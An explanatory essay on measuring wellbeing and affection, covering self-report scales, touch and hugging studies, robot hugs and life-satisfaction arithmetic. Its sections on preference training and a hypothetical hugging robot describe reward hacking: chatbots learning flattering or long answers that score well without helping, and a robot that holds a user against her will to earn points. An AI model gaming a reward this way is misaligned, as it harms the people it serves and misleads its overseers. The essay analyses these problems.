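# Measuring affection and wellbeing with AI, and what happens when a system optimises the score

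## What it means to put a number on a feeling

Psychologists, economists and government statisticians have long tried to express feelings as numbers. Gustav Fechner published a method for measuring the intensity of sensations in 1860, and the dispute over whether sensations can be measured lasted nearly a century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts. The practice spread anyway, and by 2023 close to 90% of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now collect people's ratings of chatbot replies and, unlike the statisticians, train the chatbot to raise those ratings.

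Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes for that person, and affection means fondness for a particular person, shown in conduct, including touch. Nobody can measure either directly, so anyone who wants a number has to use a proxy. A proxy is something observable that stands in for what they care about, such as an answer to a question or a tap on a thumbs-up button.

Suppose Ruth has just learned that she did not get a promotion. An app on her phone asks how she feels from 0 to 10, and she taps 4. She then rings her friend Daniel, who listens for half an hour, says little, and promises to come round on Saturday. She feels better, and when the app asks again, she taps 8. A company has gathered thousands of ratings like hers, along with the conversations that came before them, and now adjusts a chatbot until its conversations lead to more 8s.

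That story can go wrong at four places, and each has its own question:

1. Is there one thing to measure?
2. Does the report, or the outward sign, track it?
3. Does the number support the arithmetic that people do with it?
4. Does the number go on tracking the thing once someone trains a system to raise it?

### Is there one thing to measure?

Ruth's 8 measured a momentary feeling, how pleasant or unpleasant her experience was just after a phone call. If the app had asked about her life satisfaction, meaning her judgement of her life as a whole, she might have tapped 6 both times, since the call didn't change anything about her job. If it had asked her to rate the conversation, it would have measured reported satisfaction, as a chatbot's thumbs-up button does. None of these numbers measures Daniel's affection for her. She might also have tapped 8 after talking to a patient stranger on a helpline,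 and Daniel would be no less fond of her on a day when he failed to cheer her up.

The OECD advises statistical offices to measure life evaluation, affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile) separately. It also recommends separate questions about good and bad feelings, because a person can feel both strongly within a single day. By that standard, even "how do you feel, from 0 to 10?" combines two answers in one number.

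Feeling good and doing well can conflict. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain but extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit. Judging which of the two is doing better, and why, requires a view of what wellbeing consists of. Philosophers usually sort these views into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

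Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. One of them, the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, held that the value of a pleasure depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not getting it feels good. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in themselves, not just because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

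The American political philosopher John Rawls made famous the example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, fully informed about everything else she could do, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she does this for forty years and enjoys it, a hedonist and a desire theorist both have to call her life good, but an objective list theorist, whose list includes friendship and knowledge, would find almost nothing good in it. If the counting bored her but she never lost the desire to do it, the hedonist would no longer call her life good, while the desire theorist, on the simple form of the theory, still would. The list theorist's verdict would not change. In the version where she enjoys counting, she might have answered 9 on a survey, and all three philosophers could accept that 9 as perfectly accurate while still disagreeing about whether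 her life went well.

Each family of theories faces objections. Hedonists must explain why a long enough life of an oyster's faint pleasure would not be better than eighty good human years, and why so many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. Critics call list theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is that such goods benefit a person only when that person does want or enjoy them. The desire theory struggles with a drug imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy at no cost. If wellbeing were a running total of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would improve a life every day. Desire theorists have answered by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire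 not to become an addict. Parfit's case also applies to products, because one that creates a desire and then satisfies it will score well on any measure that counts only satisfied desires.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against dividing theories of wellbeing into three. Life satisfaction fits the division poorly. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute notes that social scientists like to treat life satisfaction as wellbeing itself, while philosophers barely discuss the idea. The paper argues that the view is really a desire theory about one's whole life.

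We can ask Ruth about her mood without settling which of these theories is right. Her mood is worth knowing about on all of them, if only because she wants to feel better. The disagreement starts to matter when someone labels the mood number "wellbeing".

### Does the report track the feeling?

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to measure. Researchers call the rule by which a person turns a feeling into a number on a scale a reporting function. Ruth tapped 8 to report her relief, but someone equally relieved might tap 6 because they reserve high numbers for major events such as weddings. The number can also change when the feeling does not. The OECD reports that people give higher answers on the telephone than face to face, and it warns survey designers not to put wellbeing questions straight after ones about income or victimisation.

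Researchers check validity by asking whether a question appears to concern the right thing (face validity), whether its answers agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and whether the answers behave as theory predicts (construct validity). But they cannot compare Ruth's 8 with the feeling itself.

There is no direct way to check a measure of feeling, but thermometry began in the same position. Cupples (2018) points out in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* that the makers of the first thermometers had to work out how a liquid's volume relates to its temperature without an independent way of knowing the temperature, and that the makers of quality-of-life questionnaires face the same circle. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that different liquids do not expand in proportion to one another, so even "an equal rise in temperature" depended on the liquid chosen.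 People still made reliable thermometers, so the lack of a direct check is a weak reason to give up on measuring feelings.

A measure needs to agree with other evidence, and self-reports, meaning people's own answers about their feelings or lives, do to some extent. According to the OECD, answers about life satisfaction, positive feelings and purpose correlate strongly with people's later health, and with how they do in education and work and how they vote. This is good evidence that the numbers carry information about groups, but much weaker evidence that Ruth's 8 and her neighbour's 8 stand for the same feeling, because answers can correlate with outcomes across thousands of people even if individuals use the scale very differently.

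### Does the number support the arithmetic?

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed. One member held that a law linking the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its cause was meaningless until somebody explained what it would mean to add sensations together. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) tried to resolve the dispute by arguing that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the useful question about a set of numbers is which operations they support.

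An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and the gap between 3 and 4 need not match the gap between 8 and 9. On a cardinal scale, which Stevens called an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, as in degrees Celsius. Even so, 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Ruth's scale is cardinal, her move from 4 to 8 was as large as a move from 2 to 6, but that doesn't mean she felt twice as good.

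Whether a scale is ordinal or cardinal determines whether its scores can be averaged. Suppose two chatbots have two users each. The first chatbot's users report 10 and 2, an average of 6, and the second's report 6 and 5, an average of 5.5, so the first has the higher average. But if the scale is only ordinal, any relabelling that keeps the order of the answers is as good as the original. Taking the square root of every answer keeps the order, but the averages become 2.29 and 2.34, so the second chatbot now has the higher average although nobody's feelings have changed. Comparing people also requires assuming that they turn feelings into scores in the same way, or nearly so.

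Stevens wrote that researchers strictly ought not to average ordinal numbers, but that doing so often leads to fruitful results and is wrong only to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal. Others thought he had been too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that his categories ignore decades of progress in data analysis. The OECD tells statisticians to report the average because, with only eleven possible answers, the median hardly moves over time. It also holds that a decade of research has shown such data to be meaningful for policy, though economists still dispute how much can be concluded from 0–10 answers.

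### What happens when someone trains a system to raise it?

Preference training, the usual way of fitting a chatbot to human judgement, starts from comparisons rather than scores out of ten. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two parts of its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people choose between pairs of replies to the same message, and developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores any reply. For Ruth, one reply might tell her that the panel was blind, and the other might ask what the panel said was missing. Then the developers train the chatbot to increase this score, called the reward signal, by making high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

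The Bradley–Terry model is a common statistical tool for turning people's choices between replies into scores. If replies A and B have scores a and b, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). A lead of 1 for A means that people choose it about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The scores are therefore cardinal, so the size of a gap is meaningful, even though they come from plain choices. But the gap measures how reliably people pick one reply over another, not how much good the reply does. If nearly everyone prefers the reply with the slightly warmer opening line, that reply gets a large lead even though the benefit is trivial.

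Economists did something similar long before. Because pleasure and pain are hard to observe, they took people's choices as evidence of what was good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this with much of the present popularity of desire theories. Anderson and colleagues accept that the method works where a person can judge success on the spot, as with code that runs or fails. They doubt that it works for someone in Ruth's position, who chooses between two replies before she can know which would help.

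The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a ministry might test ten-year-olds by having them read fifty words aloud. In the first year, children who do well on the test mostly also understand the stories they read. The ministry then ties school budgets to the results, and teachers start drilling word lists. Scores rise but understanding doesn't, so a high score no longer identifies the children who understand what they read.

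The same test also never measured whether children could write, a defect that the budget rule did not cause. A proxy can leave out part of what people care about from the start, or it can work well until optimisation breaks it. Ruth's 8 has both problems. It only ever recorded her mood, not whether Daniel would turn up on Saturday. It was still a decent sign of comfort as long as the 8s came mostly from conversations in which a friend listened. A chatbot in training may find other ways to get an 8, such as flattery, and the friends' conversations are no evidence that those ways comfort anyone.

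The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the replies first improves and then declines. Models have learned to write long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones, or to repeat rare scraps of text that the reward model happens to score highly. In one experiment that the textbook reproduces, researchers split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a chatbot to score well on the first model and used the second as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

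Both models in that experiment came from human preferences, so it shows training drifting away from approval, but not whether approval is a good guide to anything else. To limit the drift, developers can stop training earlier or subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. According to the textbook, these remedies reduce the problem but never remove it, because the reward is only a learned guess at what people want. A weak link between approval and wellbeing needs a different remedy. If people reliably prefer the reply that leaves them worse off a month later, a perfect model of their preferences will score that reply higher, and the only way to find out is to measure something other than approval after the month has passed.

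## Measuring a hug

On Saturday Daniel comes round, as he promised, and hugs Ruth at the door. She could rate the hug from 0 to 10, but researchers can also learn a lot about hugs without asking anyone for a score. They can time hugs with cameras, record how the nerves in the skin respond to touch, and check whether people who get more hugs catch fewer colds. Touch is the most concrete part of affection, so it ought to be the easiest to measure.

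### Timing an embrace

Ocklenburg, Fohrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Three-Dimensional Movement Analysis of Hugging in Romantic Couples and Platonic Friends*, filmed 16 romantic couples and 14 pairs of friends hugging. The two people in each pair stood about ten metres apart and listened to a recording that asked them to imagine that the other person had just passed an important test with top marks, was sad and needed a hug, or had run into them by chance. At a beep they walked towards each other and hugged. Each pair hugged fifteen times, with handshakes and high-fives in between because too many hugs in a row felt awkward.

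Fourteen cameras recorded the hugs, and software estimated the position of each person's joints from the video, so nobody had to wear markers. The researchers timed each hug from when the two people's hands passed each other on the way in to when they passed on the way out. Friends hugged for 2.88 seconds on average and couples for 7.02. The friends' average is close to the 3.2 seconds that an earlier researcher found for spontaneous embraces at the 2008 Summer Olympics.

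The length of each hug is probably the most trustworthy result, because it depends only on the first and last moments, when the tracking worked well. The software's maker does not intend it for hugging, and once two bodies overlapped it sometimes lost one of them or mixed them up. The researchers also measured the distance between the two people's feet, knees and hips, and found no reliable difference between couples and friends.

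Hug length is still only weak evidence of whether a particular pair are a couple or friends. That difference accounted for a little under a quarter of the variation in hug length between pairs. Couples' times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.10 seconds around an average of 7.02. When the pairs imagined a chance meeting, couples averaged 5.05 seconds and friends 2.07, but the couples' times were so scattered that the gap could easily have been luck.

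Hug length also depended on the occasion. Couples hugged for 8.44 seconds when one of them was supposed to be sad, over three seconds longer than for a chance meeting, though their fondness for each other presumably had not changed. But pairs who hugged for longer in one situation also did so in the others, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96, so hug length is a stable habit of a pair that researchers can measure reliably. That does not make it a measure of affection, and Ocklenburg and colleagues could compare hugs only with the labels "couple" and "friends" because they did not assess the quality or length of the relationships. Two friends of thirty years who hug for two seconds may well be fonder of each other than a couple who met last month.

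Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured the contact in finer detail in *3D Visual Tracking to Quantify Physical Contact Interactions in Human-to-Human Touch*. They used a depth camera, which records how far away each point in the picture is, to follow one person's bare hand on another's forearm. Their software calculated thirty times a second how much skin was touching, how far the hand pressed in and how fast it moved in each direction. Ten people then tried to convey messages such as sympathy, gratitude and anger by touch alone to a partner behind a curtain. The measurements were enough to tell the messages apart, and even to tell which person was touching. But a screen had told each person which message to send, so the system was distinguishing touches that people can perform without feeling the emotion.

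### Nerves that respond to stroking

Some nerve fibres in human skin are fast and let people feel the shape and texture of objects. Others are slow and are best known for carrying pain. Birznieks (2025), in *C‐tactile afferents*, describes an unusual group of slow fibres, the C-tactile fibres, which respond to very gentle stroking and seem to contribute to emotion without producing a distinct sensation. *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (2009) reports that these fibres responded most strongly when a soft brush moved across the skin at between 1 and 10 centimetres per second, which were also the speeds people rated as most pleasant.

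The match attracted attention because a physical signal seemed to rise and fall with a pleasant feeling, and makers of wellbeing questionnaires have no such signal to check answers against. Researchers usually describe the pattern with the curve P = a + bx − cx², where P is the pleasantness rating and x is the logarithm of the stroking speed. When c is positive, the curve is a hump that peaks at x = b/(2c). Very slow and very fast strokes get lower ratings than those in between.

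Average ratings can peak at a medium stroking speed even if no individual's ratings do. Suppose Ruth rates slow, medium and fast strokes 8, 6 and 2, and Daniel rates them 2, 6 and 8. Their average ratings are 5, 6 and 5, which peak at medium speed, although Ruth prefers slow strokes and Daniel prefers fast ones. *Individual Variability of Pleasantness Ratings to Stroking Touch Over Different Velocities* (2020) tested for this by pooling five earlier studies with 127 participants. Average ratings peaked at a middle speed in every study, but only 42% of participants showed this pattern individually. The paper concluded that nobody should use the curve to predict or diagnose problems in a single person.

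Crucianelli, Chancel and Ehrsson then found a higher figure in *Modeling affective touch pleasantness across skin types at the individual level*. They stroked 123 people at seven speeds, where the pooled studies had used five, and found the hump in 67% of them on hairy skin and 63% on the palm. When they tested people in two sessions, between 73% and 78% showed it. The extra speeds may explain part of the difference, since a curve is easier to detect with more points. Even if 67% of people show the hump, a machine that strokes everyone at the ideal speed would be following a rule that does not describe about a third of its users.

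Ratings can also be hard to interpret. *Is cultural context the crucial touch?* compared women in South Africa and the United Kingdom, and the South African women rated strokes at 77 on average, against 62 for the British women. The difference could be in what the women felt or only in how they reported it. The South African women also rated the strokes as much less intense, at 24 against 56, which suggests that they were not simply giving higher numbers to everything.

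A hug is firmer than a stroke and mostly still. In *Hold me or stroke me?*, Ali, Makdani and colleagues (2023) had a machine press or stroke a foam pad against people's forearms at several speeds and forces. People generally preferred a still touch to strokes that were too fast or too slow, but they liked strokes in the ideal range best. The fast fibres may matter as well. In *Aβ-CT affective touch*, Case, Madian and colleagues (2023) report that the pleasantness of both gentle stroking and deep pressure depends on them. The best-known link between nerves and pleasure concerns a caress on the arm, so applying it to Daniel's hug would need further evidence.

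### Does touch do people good?

Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) carried out a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on whether touch improves people's health. They gathered 212 studies covering almost 13,000 people and could pool the results of 137. Every pooled study compared people who received touch with people who did not. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. For adults, the overall figure was 0.52. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who received touch did better than about 70% of those who did not.

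The effects were larger for pain (0.69), anxiety at the time (0.64) and depression (0.59), and smaller for sleep and heart rate. Newborns who were touched gained more weight (0.65). These effects are substantial but probably overestimated, because small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and there were signs of this in the data. People also know whether they are being touched, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to benefit.

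For physical health, touch from an object or a robot worked about as well as touch from a person, with effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.51. For mental health it worked less well, with an effect size of 0.34 against 0.58 for human touch. Packheiser and colleagues suspected that the lack of skin contact explained the difference. Human touch with skin contact did better than human touch without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also caution that the gap between people and machines only just reached significance, and that they ran a large number of tests.

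Packheiser and colleagues also found that adults benefited about as much from the touch of a health professional as from that of a partner, relative or friend, with effects of 0.50 and 0.51, though newborns benefited more from a parent's touch. For adults, then, we can't tell from the size of the benefit whether the person touching loves the patient. They nonetheless call a positive relationship between the two people paramount, and that view is somewhat defensible, because patients can like and trust a professional.

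Very little of this evidence is about hugs, however. Most of the adults received massages, and the median session lasted 20 minutes. In 442 of the 469 adult results, one person touched another without being touched back. There are fewer studies of hugging, and it is hard to establish cause and effect from any of them.

The best-known study is *Does hugging provide stress-buffering social support?* by Cohen, Janicki-Deverts and colleagues (2015). They asked 404 healthy adults on 14 evenings whether they had quarrelled with anyone or been hugged that day. They then exposed everyone to a cold or flu virus and kept them in quarantine to see who became ill. People who had more conflicts were more likely to catch the infection, but this link was weaker among those who got more hugs. Among those infected, people who got more hugs had less severe signs of illness.

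Whether someone catches a virus doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale, so this outcome is much harder to dispute than a score out of ten. But the researchers didn't assign the hugs, and people who get a hug most days probably also have friends who cook for them, notice when they look tired and tell them to go to bed. Cohen and colleagues treated hugs as one sign of such support, and estimated that hugging accounted for about a third of the support's protective effect. The study is consistent with hugs protecting people, but also with hugs being a sign of other support that protects them.

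*Hugging a new acquaintance increases Social Interest* (von Kleist, Henschel and Dobkins, 2025) tested the effect of hugs by assigning them at random. In 2014 and 2015, student experimenters stopped strangers on a Californian campus and asked them to join a short study about touch. Some participants got a hug, and others got a handshake or no touch. When the study seemed to be over, the experimenter casually offered to show them 187 holiday photographs from Serbia. Of those who got a hug, 76% agreed to look, compared with 52% of the rest. Among those who agreed, participants who had been hugged looked at a median of 34 photographs, compared with 19 for the others.

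The 330 people in the analysis do not include 27 who refused the hug. Leaving them out could bias the comparison, because the group without hugs must have included some people who would also have refused, and such people may be less friendly to strangers. By a rough calculation from the published numbers, the figure for the hug group would fall from 76% to about 68% if all 27 had also declined to see the photographs. That is still about 15 points above the other group, so the exclusions cannot account for the whole effect. But the experimenters asked permission before each hug, and being asked may have contributed to the effect. People may also have looked at the photographs because they felt they owed a kindness in return.

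Random assignment solved the problem in Cohen's study, but the experimenters hugged people because the procedure required it, so any effects came from hugs given without fondness. As researchers isolate the effect of a hug more strictly, they measure less of the affection that usually comes with it.

### The same caress from someone else

Valeria Gazzola, a neuroscientist who also worked on the touch meta-analysis, led an experiment that changed only what people believed about a touch. For *Primary somatosensory cortex discriminates affective significance in social touch* (2012), Gazzola, Spezio and colleagues put heterosexual men in a brain scanner and led them to believe that a man or a woman was caressing them. A woman gave every caress, and she did not know who the men thought was touching them. The men found the caress more pleasant when they believed it came from a woman. Their belief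 also changed the response of the primary somatosensory cortex, a region that receives touch signals from the body.

Camera data of the kind that Xu and colleagues collected would have shown no difference between those caresses, because they felt different but had the same area, depth, speed and duration. The finding fits a weaker result from Schienle, Schlintl and Seibel (2025), in *Rapid and Unpredictable Shifts in Perceived Pleasantness of Continuous Affective Touch*. They stroked the forearms of 81 women for ten minutes and found that each extra point of liking for the experimenter, on a scale from 0 to 100, went with about half a point more pleasure. The women rated the experimenter after the stroking, so a pleasant stroke may have made the experimenter more likeable.

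In Gazzola's experiment, the men's beliefs about who was touching them left a trace in the scanner, so adding a better sensor seems the right way to fill gaps in the camera data about their experience. It doesn't help with measuring affection, because those beliefs were sometimes false and the scanner still recorded the resulting experience. If Ruth wrongly believed that Daniel was fond of her, his hug could feel just as good to her, and a perfect record of her nerves and brain would not expose the mistake. Daniel's fondness is a fact about him, and the evidence for it is how he treats her over the years. Whether anyone could turn that evidence into a score is a separate dispute.

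Measuring touch is therefore easy to confuse with measuring affection. Researchers can record the length and pressure of touch precisely, its pleasantness roughly, and its average benefit to groups. To claim that they had measured affection, they would also need to show that these numbers track how fond people are of each other. One could start by asking friends separately how close they feel, checking the answers against how they later behave towards each other, and then seeing whether closer pairs hug for longer. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that future studies record how close the partners feel.

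### Robots that hug

In *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2019), Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker padded and heated a two-armed research robot and had 30 people each rate twelve hugs from it. People preferred soft, warm hugs to hard, cold ones. They liked the robot to squeeze them, and they wanted it to let go as soon as they were ready to stop.

*The Six Hug Commandments* (Block et al., 2021) describes a purpose-built successor, HuggieBot 2.0, with an inflated, heated chest. It used a camera to detect an approaching person, and sensors to fit its arms to their size and detect when they wanted to leave. Thirty-two people each hugged it eight times and gave higher ratings when it responded to their bodies in this way.

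*In the Arms of a Robot* (2022) went further and used ratings to design the robot's behaviour. Thirty-two people rated how the robot responded when they held, rubbed, patted or squeezed it, and the researchers used the average ratings to decide which responses it should favour. Sixteen people then tried the improved version, HuggieBot 3.0, and said afterwards that they felt more understood by it. Their report may be sincere, and a hug that responds to a pat is surely better than one that doesn't. But the only thing the robot had that might count as understanding was its ability to recognise the four gestures, which it did with 88% accuracy.

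### Paying a robot by the second

Suppose a company sells Ruth a hugging robot and trains it with a reward of one point per second of contact. This seems reasonable, since couples hug for more than twice as long as friends, and the company wants customers to feel close to the robot.

At first the robot lets go when Ruth does, after 3 seconds, and earns 3 points. In training it tries small variations, and in one of them it lets go a second late and earns 4 points, which makes that behaviour more probable. After many rounds the robot holds on for 7 seconds, as long as the average couple in the motion-tracking study, and Ruth spends the last 4 seconds trying to get out.

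The measurement was accurate throughout. The mistake was about why long hugs and close bonds go together. People who are close want to hug for longer. The robot lengthened the hug without strengthening the bond, just as warming a thermometer with your thumb doesn't warm the room. Longer contact also didn't help in the studies that looked for an effect. Strangers who got a three-second hug from von Kleist's experimenters showed no more interest than those who got a one-second hug, although the study was too small to rule out a slight difference. Packheiser and colleagues found that longer sessions brought no extra benefit. In the ten-minute stroking experiment, the average pleasantness rating fell from 71 to 61, though about a third of the women reported no decline.

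The company might respond by rewarding the robot for each hug instead of each second, and the evidence for this is better. Adults in the meta-analysis benefited more from having more sessions. Von Kleist and colleagues also describe an experiment in which couples who followed an instruction to cuddle more for four weeks became more satisfied with their relationship than couples who were told to spend more time together. Touch can apparently strengthen a bond as well as express one. But those couples were already in a relationship, and each partner was free to decline. A robot rewarded for each hug would have an incentive to ask Ruth for one every time she walked past.

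Or the company could count only the seconds Ruth is still holding on. This is a much better rule, because the robot can no longer raise its score by trapping her. It has to make her want to stay, and it may well learn to be warm, squeeze gently and keep still. However, both couples and friends hugged longest when they imagined that the other person was sad. If Ruth is like them, she will hold on longest, and the robot will score highest, when she is unhappy.

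## The 0–10 life satisfaction question

The company with the hugging robot could ask Ruth how her life is going instead of counting seconds. Government statisticians have a standard question for this, which in Britain reads, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer with a whole number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The Gallup World Poll, an international survey, asks people to picture a ladder where the top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and the bottom step, 0, is the worst, and to say which step they are on.

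Ruth says 6 within a few seconds. *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2017) points out that in that time she has to decide what matters in a life, recall how hers has been going, weigh the evidence, and turn the result into one of eleven numbers. She might mark her job down for the missed promotion, mark her friendships up because of Daniel, and decide that things are slightly better than middling. The way she turns that judgement into a number is her reporting function, and the survey gives her almost no help with it, because it labels only the two ends of the scale.

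### What the answers predict

Ruth's 6 has no unit. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, call such answers "made-up" numbers and test whether they carry information anyway. Nobody can observe Ruth's satisfaction directly, so the researchers looked at what people did after answering. They used surveys that questioned the same people every year, for 20 years in Australia, 25 in the United Kingdom and 34 in Germany. People rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health, and the researchers checked who had changed jobs, moved, separated or gone into hospital by the following year.

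People with lower ratings were more likely to leave. In one result reported in Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald then compared the single rating with a set of facts about each person, including income, education, marital status, number of children and region. The rating was the better predictor in 9 of 12 comparisons, though the margins were often small. For separations in Germany, the model with the rating explained 15.4% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 15.1%. The facts were better at predicting house moves in Australia and hospital stays in the United Kingdom and Australia.

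More surprisingly, each extra point of satisfaction cut the chance of leaving by a fairly similar amount, so the graphs are close to straight lines, although the one for British couples separating bends noticeably. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people can place their feelings on a reliable numerical scale, and say that nobody yet knows how.

A straight line does not prove that the steps on the scale are equal. It combines two unknown links, one from feelings to ratings and one from feelings to actions, and a bend in one could cancel a bend in the other. That would be a strange coincidence across jobs, homes and health in three countries, so the result is still evidence for roughly equal steps. It is less direct evidence about Ruth's 6, because people in this study rated parts of their lives and she rated her whole life. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (Oparina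 and Srisuma, 2019) cites research in which overall ratings also predicted later divorce, quitting and suicide.

### Spending public money by the score

Governments use the answers to compare policies. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the unit for these comparisons, the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which weights each year of a person's life by their life satisfaction. Raising one person's answer by one point for one year is worth one WELLBY. UK Treasury guidance in 2021 valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices.

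Suppose a council can afford either debt advice or a park. The advice would raise 300 people from 3 to 4 for a year, which is 300 WELLBYs. The park would raise 700 people from 7 to 7.5 for a year, which is 350, so the council builds the park. This method lets the council compare two very different benefits by asking the people who receive them, instead of guessing how much residents value a park.

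But the result depends on the size of the steps. If going from 3 to 4 is a 20% larger improvement than going from 7 to 8, the advice is worth the equivalent of 360 and the council should have chosen it. The sum also assumes that people in debt and people near the park mean the same thing by a point, and that they know how satisfied they are.

### Are the steps equal?

Economists have long worried about whether the steps on the scale are equal. Bond and Lang (2019) strengthened this concern in *The sad truth about happiness scales* by showing that relabelling the scale can reverse almost any comparison of average happiness between two groups.

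Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answer 3 and the other half answer 8. Group A's average is 6 and group B's is 5.5, so A looks more satisfied. Replacing each answer r with r²/10 keeps the answers in the same order and leaves 0 and 10 unchanged, but 3 becomes 0.9, 6 becomes 3.6 and 8 becomes 6.4. Group A's average is now 3.6 and group B's is 3.65, so B looks more satisfied. If the scale is ordinal, both rankings are equally valid.

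We can see why by going up the scale one step at a time. Everyone in both groups reaches at least 3. All of group A climb the three steps from 3 to 6, but only half of group B do. Half of group B climb the two steps from 6 to 8, and nobody in group A does. The margin is the same on every step, so A has the higher average when the steps are equal. Relabelling with f makes the distance from 3 to 6 equal to 2.7 and the distance from 6 to 8 equal to 2.8, which gives B the higher average.

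If B were not ahead on any step, no relabelling could put it in front. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, by Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, turns this idea into a test that researchers can apply to their own results. Many results fail it, because one group is often ahead on some steps and behind on others, as A and B are.

Bond and Lang also raised a problem that relabelling doesn't capture. An answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of feelings, and two groups could be at different places within it. They found that when a survey offers three answers, we can be certain group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A picks the lowest answer, nobody in B picks the highest, and the share of A picking the highest is at least as large as the share of B picking the middle one. Real groups hardly ever meet these conditions.

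Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang replied that if the curves have different widths, another assumption of the same general kind will reverse the result. Suppose the groups have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², where the variance measures how spread out a group is. We can stretch the upper end of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where a larger c stretches it more. The averages are then level when

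c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

With averages of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.2, this gives c = 1. Any stronger stretch puts the second group ahead, because it has more people at the very top. If c is negative, the lower end needs stretching instead. Such a c exists unless the variances are exactly equal, which no survey can show.

In a separately published appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. One was the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that Americans had grown richer without reporting more happiness. Bond and Lang found that the spread of happiness narrowed as incomes grew. If the worst levels of unhappiness are much lower than they appear from the survey answers, having fewer people at the bottom would mean a large gain in average happiness.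 The paradox disappeared at a c of about −0.68, a milder skew than that of American incomes, but the link between income and happiness became positive and statistically significant only at about −2.25.

Comparing medians avoids the problem, because the median is the answer of the person in the middle and relabelling cannot change who that person is. Oparina and Srisuma recommend reading the standard statistical models as comparisons of medians. However, a council choosing between debt advice and a park needs to add up gains across everyone, which a median doesn't do.

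### How unequal are they?

People can defend life satisfaction scores without claiming that the steps between them are exactly equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scale is to cardinal, not just whether it is ordinal or cardinal. Answering that requires a measure of how uneven the steps are.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose a measure, C, of how unequal the ten gaps in satisfaction between neighbouring answers are. C is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation they could have. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. This would happen if, for example, everyone who answered 0 to 4 were equally satisfied, and everyone who answered 5 to 10 were equally satisfied at a higher level.

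For f(r) = r²/10, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Their standard deviation is about 0.57, and the largest possible on a 0–10 scale is 3, so C is about 0.19. Much less distortion would also reverse the example. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, groups A and B tie when C is about 0.05, with each one-point gap between 3 and 6 about 0.82 wide and each one between 6 and 8 about 1.22 wide.

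In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States the life satisfaction question and then showed them a slider for each answer. They arranged the sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds when they answered. The sliders started in random places so that the layout wouldn't suggest an answer. Everyone had to spend at least a minute on the task, and an earlier exercise tested whether they understood what the distances meant.

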